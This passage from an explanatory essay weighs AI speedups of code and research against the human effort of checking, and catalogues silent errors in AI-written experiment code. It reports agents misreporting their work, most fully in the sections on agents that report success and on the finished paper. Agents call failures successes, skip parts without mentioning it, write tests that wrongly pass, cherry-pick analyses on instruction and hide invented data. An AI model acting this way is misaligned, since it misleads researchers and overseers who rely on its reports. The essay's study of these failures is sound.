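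Epoch AI, a research group, applied a similar method to 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier, they produced code that would have taken an engineer more than 24 hours by hand. These figures are also an upper limit on the time saved, and they don't include the time other people spent reviewing the code.

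In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased their speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. For example, someone might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard might not matter much to the project. This gap would exist even if the dashboard were perfect and needed no checking.

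Both figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions about value. It found public work by only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

### Anthropic's figures

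In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would without it. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower.

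Anthropic's engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing. The company doesn't report how many hours they spend on review or how long changes wait for it, so its account can't show how much time the bottleneck in human review takes.

The largest gains came on a task that a computer can score. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

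This is what we would expect if the claim about checking is right, because a program can time the code and run the checks with hardly any human effort. However, the 52× figure measures how much faster the code runs, not how much faster a researcher works, and Anthropic warns that it depends on how inefficient the original code was. Wei's verifier's law could also explain the result. If models learn best from tasks that can be scored automatically, they may be better at this kind of work regardless of how much effort people save on checking.

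METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial with a similar task. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes an AI model, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8×. This design avoids having people refuse to work without AI, but it can only compare one model with another.

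### How much more research comes from eight times as much code

In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what Anthropic's eightfold increase in code means for research. The simplest version of the calculation treats research output as a combination of code and everything else a researcher does:

research output = code^*β* × other work^(1 − *β*)

Here *β* is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, which Kwa assumes was half. If the amount of code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

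The formula assumes a particular relationship between code and other work, but the total gain is similar under other assumptions. If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers would move their time away from coding. To produce eight times as much code, they would then need AI to help them write about 23 times as much per hour, and the hours freed for other work would bring the total gain to 2.75×. If code can easily replace other work, researchers would spend more time coding, so a much smaller speedup per hour would produce the eightfold rise, and the total gain would be about 2.9×.

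Kwa also considers reasons why the gain could be lower. If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the estimate falls to 2.3–2.7×. AI-written code may also be wordier. In METR's 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for similar tasks, though this figure is very uncertain. Allowing for both effects lowers the estimate to about 2×. Researchers might also write code that adds little to their research, partly because writing it with AI is fun. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5×, though others at METR disagree.

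A company's overall research progress speeds up by less than its researchers' output, because progress also depends on computing power. Using a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Kwa calculates that if researchers got 2.83 times as much done, progress would be 1.77 times as fast.

This model doesn't include checking as a separate factor. It assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, which won't be true if engineers review new code less carefully. But it shows that eight times as much code could produce less than three times as much research even if checking took no extra time.

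A later investigation suggests that the overall gain may now be larger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's internal data, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the previous pace, with estimates ranging from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on the analysis. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration.

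METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is evidence against human review soon stopping progress at Anthropic. But much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers that are easy to check, so the finding may not apply to messier research.

Anthropic has also changed its position. In April it said that AI was well short of doubling the company's pace of progress. By November it said it might soon reach its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which requires such a doubling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already reached it.

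### How much of the gap is due to checking

Four studies of developers outside the AI companies help to show where the extra code goes. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people share and review code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. For people who used every kind of tool, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, activity rose by these amounts:

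| Stage | Activity compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3× |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to human bottlenecks, including the review of pull requests. But the increase shrinks by a factor of about seven between lines of code and pull requests, before formal review begins, and by about two after that. Some of the earlier drop may come from developers checking and discarding code themselves, but much of it is probably because lines of code are a poor measure of work.

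Their results for autocomplete support the same conclusion. These tools suggest code while a person types, so the person sees each piece right away and no large batch builds up for review. Even so, lines of code rose by 228% but releases rose by only 10%.

Some of the finished software also seems to have little value. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in three of the four marketplaces they examined, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. A growing share of new apps didn't attract even a modest number of users. Faster code review wouldn't solve that problem and might add to the number of unused apps.

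The evidence that checking limits the gains is stronger inside companies, where employees usually have to approve one another's code. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The number of completed tasks didn't rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and more of the changes needed revision.

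Chen and Stratton conclude that code review is the bottleneck. That fits their data well, but part of the delay may come from the quality of the code. If agents write worse code, reviewers will send more of it back, and developers will lose time to repairs as well as to checking. Chen and Stratton have since extended the data to August 2026. In *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, Woodruff (2026) finds further support in the extended data for the view that developers produce code faster than they can read it.

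Companies can also avoid the bottleneck by checking less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The paper attributes a gain of about 1.5× to AI and the rest to changes across the company.

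The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled as well. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI tools reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviewers commented on 21% of pull requests, down from about 39%.

If pull requests per developer rose 2.09-fold while the share with a written human review fell from 39% to 21%, the number per developer with such a review rose by only about 13% (2.09 × 21/39 ≈ 1.13). This gives a rough estimate of how much the gain depended on lighter review. It somewhat overstates that dependence, because a reviewer can read a change carefully, find nothing wrong and approve it without a comment.

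The company's records show no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The extra review may therefore have been unnecessary for much of this code. But people undo a change only after noticing a problem, so these records would miss many silent errors.

Automated review doesn't seem to have removed the burden of checking. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Respondents typically spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review, and those who used AI to help found it no easier to keep up. People with the heaviest workloads may be the most likely to use such tools, which could hide a benefit. In one part of the survey, 56% said they now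 put more effort into verifying that a change addresses the right problem, which automated tests can't confirm for them.

None of these studies measured the hours people spent checking to the same standard before and after AI, so nobody can say what percentage of the gap between eight times as much code and perhaps two or three times as much research is due to checking. Most of the gap probably comes from wordy code, low-value tasks and the parts of research that aren't coding. Checking seems to matter more once a change is ready for review, when either checking slows the work down, as in Chen and Stratton's firms, or people check less, as at the company that doubled its output.

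Unlike these developers, most researchers seem to have no colleague who reviews their code, judging by the survey by O'Brien and colleagues. A researcher who checks AI-written code therefore uses the time that AI was supposed to save. If the researcher skips the check, there is no queue of pull requests where the missing review would be visible.

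## Errors in experiment code that do not show themselves

Skipping the check is riskier with experiment code than with most product code, because nobody complains about a wrong result when the right one is unknown. If an evaluation script prints 74% when the correct figure is 68%, a researcher who hoped for an improvement may publish the 74% as a finding.

Product code can also look right and be wrong, but somebody usually knows how it should behave. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), GPT-5 tried to fix 50 software problems five times each. On 19 of them, it submitted a repair in all five attempts, and all five were wrong. The benchmark exposed these failures because its makers already had a correct repair for each problem, which a researcher with a new experiment lacks. Rerunning the agent and comparing the results would have been misleading, because its wrong repairs to the same problem closely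 resembled one another.

A bug can make an experiment's results look encouraging. Liu, in *The Engineering Foundations in Empirical AI Safety*, gives the example of an experiment on reward hacking, in which an AI model exploits a flaw in its scoring instead of doing the task. If a bug fixes the reward at zero, cheating cannot raise the model's reward and the model responds at random. A researcher may then conclude that it refused to cheat.

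Agents make many kinds of mistakes in experiments. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published findings, lists several, including missing normalisation, wrongly extracted answers and experiments run on only a few samples. The four errors below are common in machine learning, and a check that takes little effort can expose each of them.

### Test data that leaks into training

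Researchers hold back part of their data as a test set to measure how well a model does on examples it hasn't seen. Leakage defeats this purpose by letting information from the test set into training. *scicode-lint* illustrates it with normalisation, which rescales data by subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread. The faulty code joins the training and test data and calculates the mean and spread from both. The correct code calculates them from the training data alone and applies them to both sets. The two versions differ by a couple of lines, and both run without a warning.

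That mistake often changes the score very little. It is usually worse if the same items appear in both the training and test sets, because the model can memorise their answers. A model that gets 70% of new items right would score 76% if a fifth of the test items were copies from the training data and it got all of those right.

The simplest check for copies is to count the items that appear in both sets, which takes one line of code. To find other leaks, a researcher can corrupt the labels on purpose. If 20% of the labels in a two-way classification are wrong at random, no model should score much above 80% on the test set, so a score of 90% means that the corrupted answers have leaked. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* used this method to test AI systems that carry out whole research projects, and found no leakage of this kind in one of them, The AI Scientist v2. But the code of another,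 Agent Laboratory, showed that it had used only part of the test data to save time, which the resulting paper didn't mention.

Corrupting the labels doesn't expose the normalisation error, because the mean and spread are calculated without them. To find it, someone has to read the lines that split and rescale the data. The *scicode-lint* tool, in which a small AI model answers prepared questions about a script, can help. On a set of human-labelled notebooks, it found every case of leakage during preprocessing, though about a third of its warnings were false. It found no cases of overlap between the training and test sets, which the one-line count would catch.

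### Masks and labels applied wrongly

Language models process text in small pieces called tokens. To handle several texts at once, programs usually add filler tokens to the shorter ones until all have the same length. A mask marks which tokens to ignore. If the scoring code doesn't apply the mask, the score includes the filler tokens, which are very easy to predict.

Suppose the average text has 60 real tokens and 40 filler tokens, and a model predicts half of the real tokens and all of the filler. Its true accuracy is 50%, but the script prints 70% because it counts the filler. This can also distort a comparison between two methods, since a method that produces shorter texts gets more filler and therefore a better score.

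In the mask that excludes filler tokens from the score, some software libraries use a 1 to mean "keep" and others use it to mean "ignore", so an agent that combines two libraries can easily reverse the mask. A researcher can check by replacing the model's predictions for the filler tokens with nonsense and rescoring. If the score changes, the mask isn't working.

Labels can go wrong in the same way, for instance if one data set uses 1 for "harmful" and another uses it for "safe". Scoring code can also reject correct answers. Liu describes a benchmark script that accepted "$5" but not "5 dollars", which lowered DeepSeek-R1's ranking. The easiest check is to read ten random examples with their labels and scores. This quickly exposes a reversed label but often misses rare errors. A mistake that affects 2% of examples has only an 18% chance of appearing among the ten.

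### Baselines run with worse settings

A baseline is an existing method that researchers compare with a new one. If they tune the new method carefully but run the baseline with its default settings, the new method may win because of the settings. The comparison would then be wrong even if neither program had a bug.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe a coding agent that implemented baselines with settings it made up instead of the ones in the research plan. In another case, an AI system went on to test its hypothesis even though the baseline was performing 95% below its established level, so low that almost any method would have beaten it.

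If the baseline has a published score on the same data, comparing that score with the baseline's score in the experiment takes a minute. The researcher can also switch off the new part of the new method. If the method still beats the baseline, something other than the new idea explains the difference. Neither check guarantees a fair comparison, because the best settings for one method may be poor ones for another. Giving both methods the same number of tuning runs is fairer, and it takes computing time but little of the researcher's time.

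### Failed steps replaced by a default value

An agent can keep a program running by supplying a default value whenever a step fails. Columbia DAPLab's *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026) describes a journal app that should summarise each entry with AI. The agent had used a placeholder instead of a real access key, so every request failed and the app displayed a stock sentence, "Today was a good day…". A user who had described a terrible day would notice the mistake, but in an experiment the stock answer would be recorded as an ordinary data point.

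Here is an invented example in full. A researcher wants to know whether a new training method makes a model less likely to give harmful answers. An agent writes this script:

```
for prompt in harmful_prompts:
    try:
        answer = ask(model, prompt)
    except Timeout:
        answer = ""
    scores.append(is_harmful(answer))
print(mean(scores))
```

If the model takes too long, the script records an empty answer and moves on. An empty answer isn't harmful, so it counts as a safe response. Suppose the new training has no effect on harmfulness but makes the model's answers longer, so that 400 of 1,000 requests time out. The invented results are:

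| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Timeouts | 0 | 400 |
| Harmful answers | 200 | 120 |
| Harmful share that the script prints | 20% | 12% |
| Harmful share of real answers | 20% | 20% |

The researcher would conclude that the training prevents two fifths of harmful answers. The difference is almost five times its standard error, so a significance test would support the false conclusion. Rerunning the experiment with the same time limit would support it too.

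Disconnecting the model exposes the bug, because every request fails and the script still prints 0% harmful. A more obvious test, replacing the model with a stand-in that always gives a harmful answer, misses the bug because the stand-in never times out and the script correctly prints 100%. The simplest check is to print the number of empty answers next to the result.

Dropping the empty answers would give the correct 20% here, but only because harmful and harmless answers were equally likely to time out. If harmful answers tend to be longer, for example because they contain detailed instructions, more of them will time out and the figure will still be too low. The researcher should raise the time limit and send the failed requests again.

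Outside services can cause the same problem by returning an empty result when they should return an error. In *SilentProbe* (2026), 94 of 192 agent runs ended with an empty result. Agents tried a different search term in only 11 of them, and none of those attempts found the data. Most of the agents' answers included some hedging, but in 41% of the silent failures the agent gave a false negative, such as telling the user that no matching records exist, and in 12% it made up a figure.

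### OpenAI's field report on scientific software

*Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, 2026), a field report from OpenAI and its partners, describes eight projects in which people used coding agents to update, speed up or rewrite scientific software, mostly in biology. Several of the agents' errors passed checks that sound convincing.

One project used GPT-5.2 to rewrite bayesm in Rust, a faster programming language. Economists use bayesm, a statistics package, to model consumer choices. On the package's main model, the Rust version ran 2.3 to 9.5 times as fast as the original, depending on the set-up, and its average estimates stayed within the chosen tolerance of a quarter of a standard deviation. An engineer spent less than five hours prompting and guiding GPT-5.2.

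The agents then added a method called HART, which lets people's preferences depend on their characteristics in more complicated ways. On data from 946 bank customers, the new version's predictions correlated at 0.991 with those of the original HART software. Yet for 11 of the 14 coefficients, the average across customers was off by more than a quarter of a standard deviation, and one was off by 1.2 standard deviations. The number of failures varied with the random seed, but no setting of the faulty version brought it to zero.

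A high correlation means only that two sets of numbers rise and fall together. The predictions 2, 6 and 10 correlate perfectly with the correct values 1, 5 and 9, although all three are wrong. The HART error came from a setting that controls how strongly the method pulls its estimates towards zero. The original adjusts this setting for each coefficient, but the agents had replaced it with one fixed number. After the developers corrected this error and a separate slowdown, the rewrite ran 2.6 times as fast as the original.

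The agents also added new samplers, which are procedures that estimate a model's parameters by drawing many random values. Such a sampler should take large steps for parameters with a wide range of plausible values and small steps for those with a narrow range. The agents' code did the opposite. It passed its first test because the parameters of the test model all had similar ranges. It failed only on a second model, in which one range was about nine times as wide as the others.

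Another sampler bug went unnoticed when the developers compared average estimates. They found it through simulation-based calibration, which works as follows:

1. Draw a "true" parameter value at random from the range the model assumes.
2. Simulate data from that value.
3. Run the sampler on the simulated data.
4. Record where the true value ranks among the sampler's draws.

Over hundreds of repetitions with a correct sampler, the true value falls at each rank about equally often, but with the faulty sampler it fell too often near one end of the ranking. This check takes a lot of computing time, but once it is set up, a person can read the result from a single chart.

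In a different project, a data-compression library called svb, the agent repeatedly replaced the required method with a simpler, incorrect one and wrote plausible tests that the incorrect one passed. The developer, James Ferguson, caught these errors by reading the code after every round of changes. In a project called HelixForge, a faulty check raised a false alarm, and the agents changed correct code in response.

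The report also describes large successes. RustQC replaced 15 quality-control tools for genetic data, produced equivalent numbers, and cut their combined running time on one large data set from over 15 hours to under 15 minutes. A rewrite of STAR, a widely used program for locating genetic sequences, matched the original on more than 99.8% of a test set. Agents cut the running time of HI.SIM, a program that simulates genetic data, by 31% with almost no human involvement and exactly the same output.

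In all three cases, an existing program supplied the right answers, so a computer could do most of the comparing. Even so, Philip Ewels, who led the RustQC project, had most of the code within days but needed another month of close supervision to match the original tools on unusual inputs. The project probably still saved a great deal of time, because writing all the code by hand would have been an enormous task and Ewels never read it line by line.

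The people who did the projects chose and described them afterwards, and nobody measured the hours saved. The report is therefore good evidence of how silent errors arise and how people catch them, but it can't show how common these errors are.

### Agents that report success

A researcher who doesn't read the code may rely on the agent's summary. Trehan and Chopra tested how well that works when AI does nearly all the work. They built a system of six AI agents that proposed ideas, planned experiments and evaluated results, while Claude Code wrote and ran the code. The system attempted four machine learning projects, and three failed.

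One of the failed projects was meant to combine a planning method with a model that learns how its environment behaves. When training ran out of time after 1% of its steps, the coding agent switched to a simpler, standard method, so the new code could run but no longer tested the idea.

The agents also described obvious failures as successes. According to the online version of *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet*, they called an error of exactly zero and placeholder reward signals "successful hypothesis validation". The evaluating agent missed such problems partly because it read the coding agent's reports instead of the raw logs.

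The fourth project analysed how models respond to attempts to get around their safety training, and needed no training runs. It led to a paper that passed human and AI review and a code audit at Agents4Science 2025, a conference for research by AI systems. Even in this project, some of the output was meaningless, and nobody flagged it until a person stepped in. Four projects are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the models date from 2025, so the study is more useful as a list of things to check.

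Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay by Ryan Greenblatt, describes similar behaviour in the newer models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published paper and try some variations. The model often skipped substantial parts without mentioning this in its summary. In another case, a script for setting up new machines printed errors, but the agent reported only that the task was done. Greenblatt found out about the errors when the machines didn't work.

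In a similar case, Greenblatt had agents build a set of multi-step reasoning questions, but the questions already contained the answer to one of the steps. When asked to show some of the data, the AI presented a neat sample and mentioned no problem, but it pointed out the flaw immediately when Greenblatt asked whether there were any issues. It also usually admitted to unfinished work when asked directly. Asking takes almost no time, though a reassuring reply is weak evidence that the work is sound.

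Agents' own tests can also give false reassurance. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. The model added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests all passed because they still tested the old code. Greenblatt also noticed that agents generally tend to choose narrow tests they expect to pass over running the program from start to finish.

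Greenblatt often leaves agents to work alone on hard tasks, and expects these problems to be much rarer in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. Greenblatt gives about a 70% chance that the behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year, but expects something similar to persist on tasks that are very hard to check. As a rough measure of how common the worst cases are, *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that the agent claimed success or results based on fake evidence in 26% of the failed coding-agent runs it examined.

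### How often reviewers find these mistakes

Most studies of this question test AI reviewers. For *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected 92 real cases in which a paper's code didn't match its description, from public bug reports and attempts to reproduce papers. The best of 22 models found 46.7% of them. In *Dude*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had several AI agents compare the paper and the code, which improved on earlier methods by up to 22.8%. People had already noticed all 92 *SciCoQA* cases, so the models may do worse on errors that nobody has spotted.

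What an AI reviewer flags also depends on its instructions. Dong's AI reviewer flagged 73% of the faulty scientific code and 36% of the correct code when its instructions named the step that each piece of code was meant to perform. When the instructions gave the whole research problem as the task, it flagged 88% of the faulty code and 69% of the correct code, sometimes because code for one step didn't solve the whole problem.

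The *scicode-lint* tool found at least one apparent bug in 24 of 32 published papers whose code it could check. An AI model, not a person, confirmed these bugs, and some of them only made the code slow or hard to rerun. The model confirmed only 24% of the warnings that the tool rated critical, such as those about data leakage.

An error that gets past review can also damage later work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents worked through chains of twenty requests from the histories of real software projects. They could complete most requests individually but only about half of the chains, largely because they built on earlier mistakes they hadn't noticed. When asked to review code, they could barely tell correct code from incorrect code.

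None of these studies measured how often human reviewers find honest mistakes in research code. The detection rate *s* in the speedup formula is therefore unknown for the most common case, where a researcher reads an agent's script.

### What the cheap checks leave uncovered

Most of the checks above are of three types. Known-answer tests compare the output with a known result, such as a published baseline score or a small case worked out by hand. Simulated-data tests run the code on data with an effect of known size, or no effect, to see whether the output matches. Deliberately broken controls remove something the result should depend on, such as the connection to the model or the link between examples and labels, to see whether the result disappears.

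An agent can write any of these checks in minutes. The researcher has to decide what the answer should be before seeing the output, and make sure that the check can fail. For a short experiment this may take less than an hour, so the researcher can still save a lot of time if the experiment would have taken days to write by hand.

But each check detects only certain errors. The harmful stand-in model passed because it never timed out. Simulated data tend to be cleaner than real data, and Ewels found that many of RustQC's errors appeared only on real data sets of realistic size. If a researcher wrongly assumes that answers are missing at random and builds that assumption into both the simulation and the analysis, the two will agree despite the error. Shuffling the labels reduces both a badly tuned baseline and a well-tuned new method to chance, so it can't reveal an unfair comparison.

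Reading the code can reveal errors that nobody thought to test for, as it did in svb, but it takes longer the more code there is. A sensible compromise is to run the quick checks on everything and read only the parts that determine the main result: how the code splits the data, what it counts as a correct answer, and what it does when a step fails. Even a careful reader can miss a mistake there, and code that does exactly what the researcher intended can still apply the wrong statistical test or report only the most favorable of several analyses.

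## Data analyses that look right and are wrong

A script can have no bugs and still give a wrong answer to the researcher's question. Analysing data means deciding which cases to include, what to measure, which statistical model to fit and which groups to compare. An agent makes many of these decisions while it writes the code, often without mentioning them. Different reasonable choices can lead to different answers.

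### Four answers from ten patients

In an invented example, a researcher wants to know whether an exercise programme helps people walk further after a hip operation. Ten patients take a six-minute walking test twice, some weeks apart, and five of them join the programme in between. The five who don't join improve from an average of 300 metres to 320. Four of the five who join improve from an average of 240 metres to 290. The fifth gives up after one session and drops from 290 metres to 140.

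The analysis can compare either the final distances or the improvements, and it can include or exclude the patient who gave up. The apparent effect of the programme is then:

| | All ten patients | Without the patient who gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Final distance | −60 m | −30 m |
| Improvement | −10 m | +30 m |

All four figures are calculated correctly, so they would all pass a unit test. The final distance is a poor measure because the patients who joined were weaker to begin with. Whether to count the fifth patient depends on the question. A hospital deciding whether to offer the programme should count that patient, because some patients will always give up. A researcher who wants to know what the exercises do for people who complete them has a reason to leave the patient out. But if the patient stopped because the exercises hurt, leaving them out hides the harm.

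Ten patients are too few to support a conclusion, but an analyst with ten thousand would face the same choices, and the four answers would still differ.

### Rerunning a published analysis

One way to check a study is to run its code on its data and see whether the published numbers come out. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps with this check and two harder ones. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours with a paper from a leading social science journal. The teams had to reproduce selected results, look for errors in the code and data, and propose two robustness checks, extra analyses that test whether a finding holds under other reasonable choices.

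Human-only teams worked without AI, and AI-assisted teams used ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and could not read the paper, the code or the data themselves.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
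| Teams with two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

A major error is one that could affect the paper's claims, such as a mistake in building the outcome variable. Teams with ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors as human-only teams. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, unlike the difference in minor errors. The experiment doesn't show why teams with ChatGPT found fewer major errors. Perhaps people who could ask ChatGPT about the code read less of it themselves. In later interviews, AI-assisted participants said that AI had sped up their work, but they reproduced the results no faster than the human-only teams.

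The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o between February and November 2024, so the 37% is badly out of date. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* that Claude Code and Codex can now reproduce a large share of published findings from the original data and code. But their result on reproduction doesn't show whether people working with current agents would still overlook major errors.

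The experiment also shows that a successful rerun doesn't prove the code is correct. Brodeur and colleagues included papers they knew had coding errors, and the code for these papers still produced the published numbers. A rerun confirms that the numbers came from the code, but it repeats any errors in that code, such as merging two data sets wrongly.

### Rebuilding an analysis from its description

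A more demanding check is to rewrite the analysis from the paper's description, without seeing the original code. This used to take so much work that people rarely did it. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues) had AI agents do it for 48 social science papers whose results people had already reproduced. The agents received the data, a description of the methods and empty results tables, and had to fill in the numbers.

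Depending on the agent, 78% to 91% of the estimated effects had the same sign as in the paper. Always guessing "positive" would have been right for 68%. With the best agent, over 80% of the estimates fell within the original's 95% confidence interval. These figures exclude the estimates that the agents failed to produce, almost a fifth on average. A paper took between 8 and 35 minutes and cost between about $1 and $7.50 where the team could measure this. For comparison, Brodeur and colleagues cite an average of $365 for having people reproduce an economics paper with its code.

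The slow part is finding out afterwards why the numbers differ. In the tables that matched poorly, an AI model traced roughly eight to ten discrepancies per paper for each agent. If a researcher spent 15 minutes on each, that would add two hours or more. The most common cause was that the paper's description was incomplete or didn't match the code. In one data set, for example, Democrats were coded as 200, but this wasn't in the paper. Claude Code assumed the value was 100, a mistake that can produce a plausible-looking analysis of the wrong party's voters.

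Agents also get different results when they repeat the same analysis. Kohler and colleagues ran two agents three times each on 20 papers. The agents' results matched the originals about equally well overall in each run, but about half of the individual estimates differed significantly between runs. A single rebuild that differs from the original is therefore weak evidence of an error in the original.

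Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, also found that agents reproduced general conclusions more reliably than exact figures. They asked Claude Code and Codex to reproduce 72 estimates from a published study of immigration and public support for social policy. Both agents matched the estimates exactly when given the original code, apart from one misprint in the published table. When given only the methods description, they matched at most about 1% of the estimates exactly, but got the direction and statistical significance right for 69% (Claude Code) and 78% (Codex).

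Four undocumented decisions accounted for much of the difference. One was how to treat an income of 999,996, which meant the person hadn't answered. Making these decisions differently changed the sample by up to about 1,000 people.

Even a perfect match doesn't show that the method is right. In the walking example, an agent told to compare final distances among all ten patients would get the same −60 metres every time.

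### Choosing the conclusion after seeing the results

To test a choice of method, someone has to try other methods. Breznau and colleagues gave 73 research teams the same data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A later analysis linked the teams' prior views on immigration to the models they chose and what they reported.

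Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues gave the same task to Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each. Codex tried about 18 analyses per run, similar to a human team, and Claude Code tried about 53. Most of the estimates were indistinguishable from zero, as were most of the human teams'. Claude Code concluded in 2 of its 20 runs that the data supported the hypothesis, and Codex did so in 3.

The team then added an instruction to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. With this instruction, Claude Code reported support in 18 of 20 runs, and Codex in 5. Yet Claude Code's estimates hardly changed. The share that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 19% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

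The difference was in how Claude Code got from the estimates to a verdict. Under the ordinary instructions, 11 of its 20 plans contained an explicit rule for the verdict, such as reporting support only if at least four of six effects were negative and significant. With the new instruction, 12 plans had no such rule, and at least 10 of those 12 runs concluded that the hypothesis was supported. In another run, the agent wrote that the answer depended on how it summarised the results, then used the summary that favoured the hypothesis.

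A researcher who checked only that the quoted estimates appeared in the output would find nothing wrong with these reports. Even under the ordinary instructions, an average run by Claude Code contained about ten significantly negative estimates, enough to fill a persuasive table. The researcher would need to see the other forty or so estimates to notice the problem.

The instruction openly asked for cherry-picking, so the result doesn't show that agents cherry-pick unprompted. Telling the agents only that they were social scientists who believed immigration strongly reduces support had no clear effect on their estimates or verdicts. But in their other study, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues found that subtle wording can push agents to search for confirming analyses. A researcher who writes "show that the programme works" when they mean "test whether it works" may be taking a bigger risk than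 they realise.

Selecting among analyses can mislead even when nobody wants a particular answer. Suppose a treatment has no effect and each analysis has a 5% chance of finding a significant one anyway. The chance that at least one analysis comes out significant is 23% with five independent analyses and 92% with fifty. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the true figures are lower. But an agent can run fifty analyses in the time a person needs for one, and readers of the paper can't correct for this unless they know how many there were.

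### What the finished paper leaves out

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah of Carnegie Mellon University looked for selection of this kind in two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task so that the systems couldn't have seen it, and tested for four faults.

The first problem was choosing easy benchmarks. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest level when the task description included the best existing score on each benchmark, compared with 18% when the description left those scores out. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four benchmarks on the list, whatever they were.

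The team found no data leakage in either system when it used the corrupted labels described earlier. But in four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies of 97% to 100%, when the corrupted labels should have capped them at about 70% or 80%. It had replaced the data with smaller or invented datasets, and its papers didn't always disclose this. The impossible scores were quick to spot, but finding the cause required reading the code.

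In the test for misused metrics, the systems could choose between two equally valid measures that gave different results. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first, and The AI Scientist v2 sometimes substituted a measure of its own. Neither system consistently reported the measure that made its results look better.

Both systems showed the last fault, which is to report whatever scores best on the test data. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah gave each system five candidate experiments to choose from, then swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never picked that candidate before the swap, but picked it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. A candidate chosen this way may have scored well on that test set only by luck.

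The team then had an AI auditor look for the four faults, first using only the paper and then using the logs and code as well. Half of the projects contained the fault the auditor was looking for, and the team had planted some of these faults.

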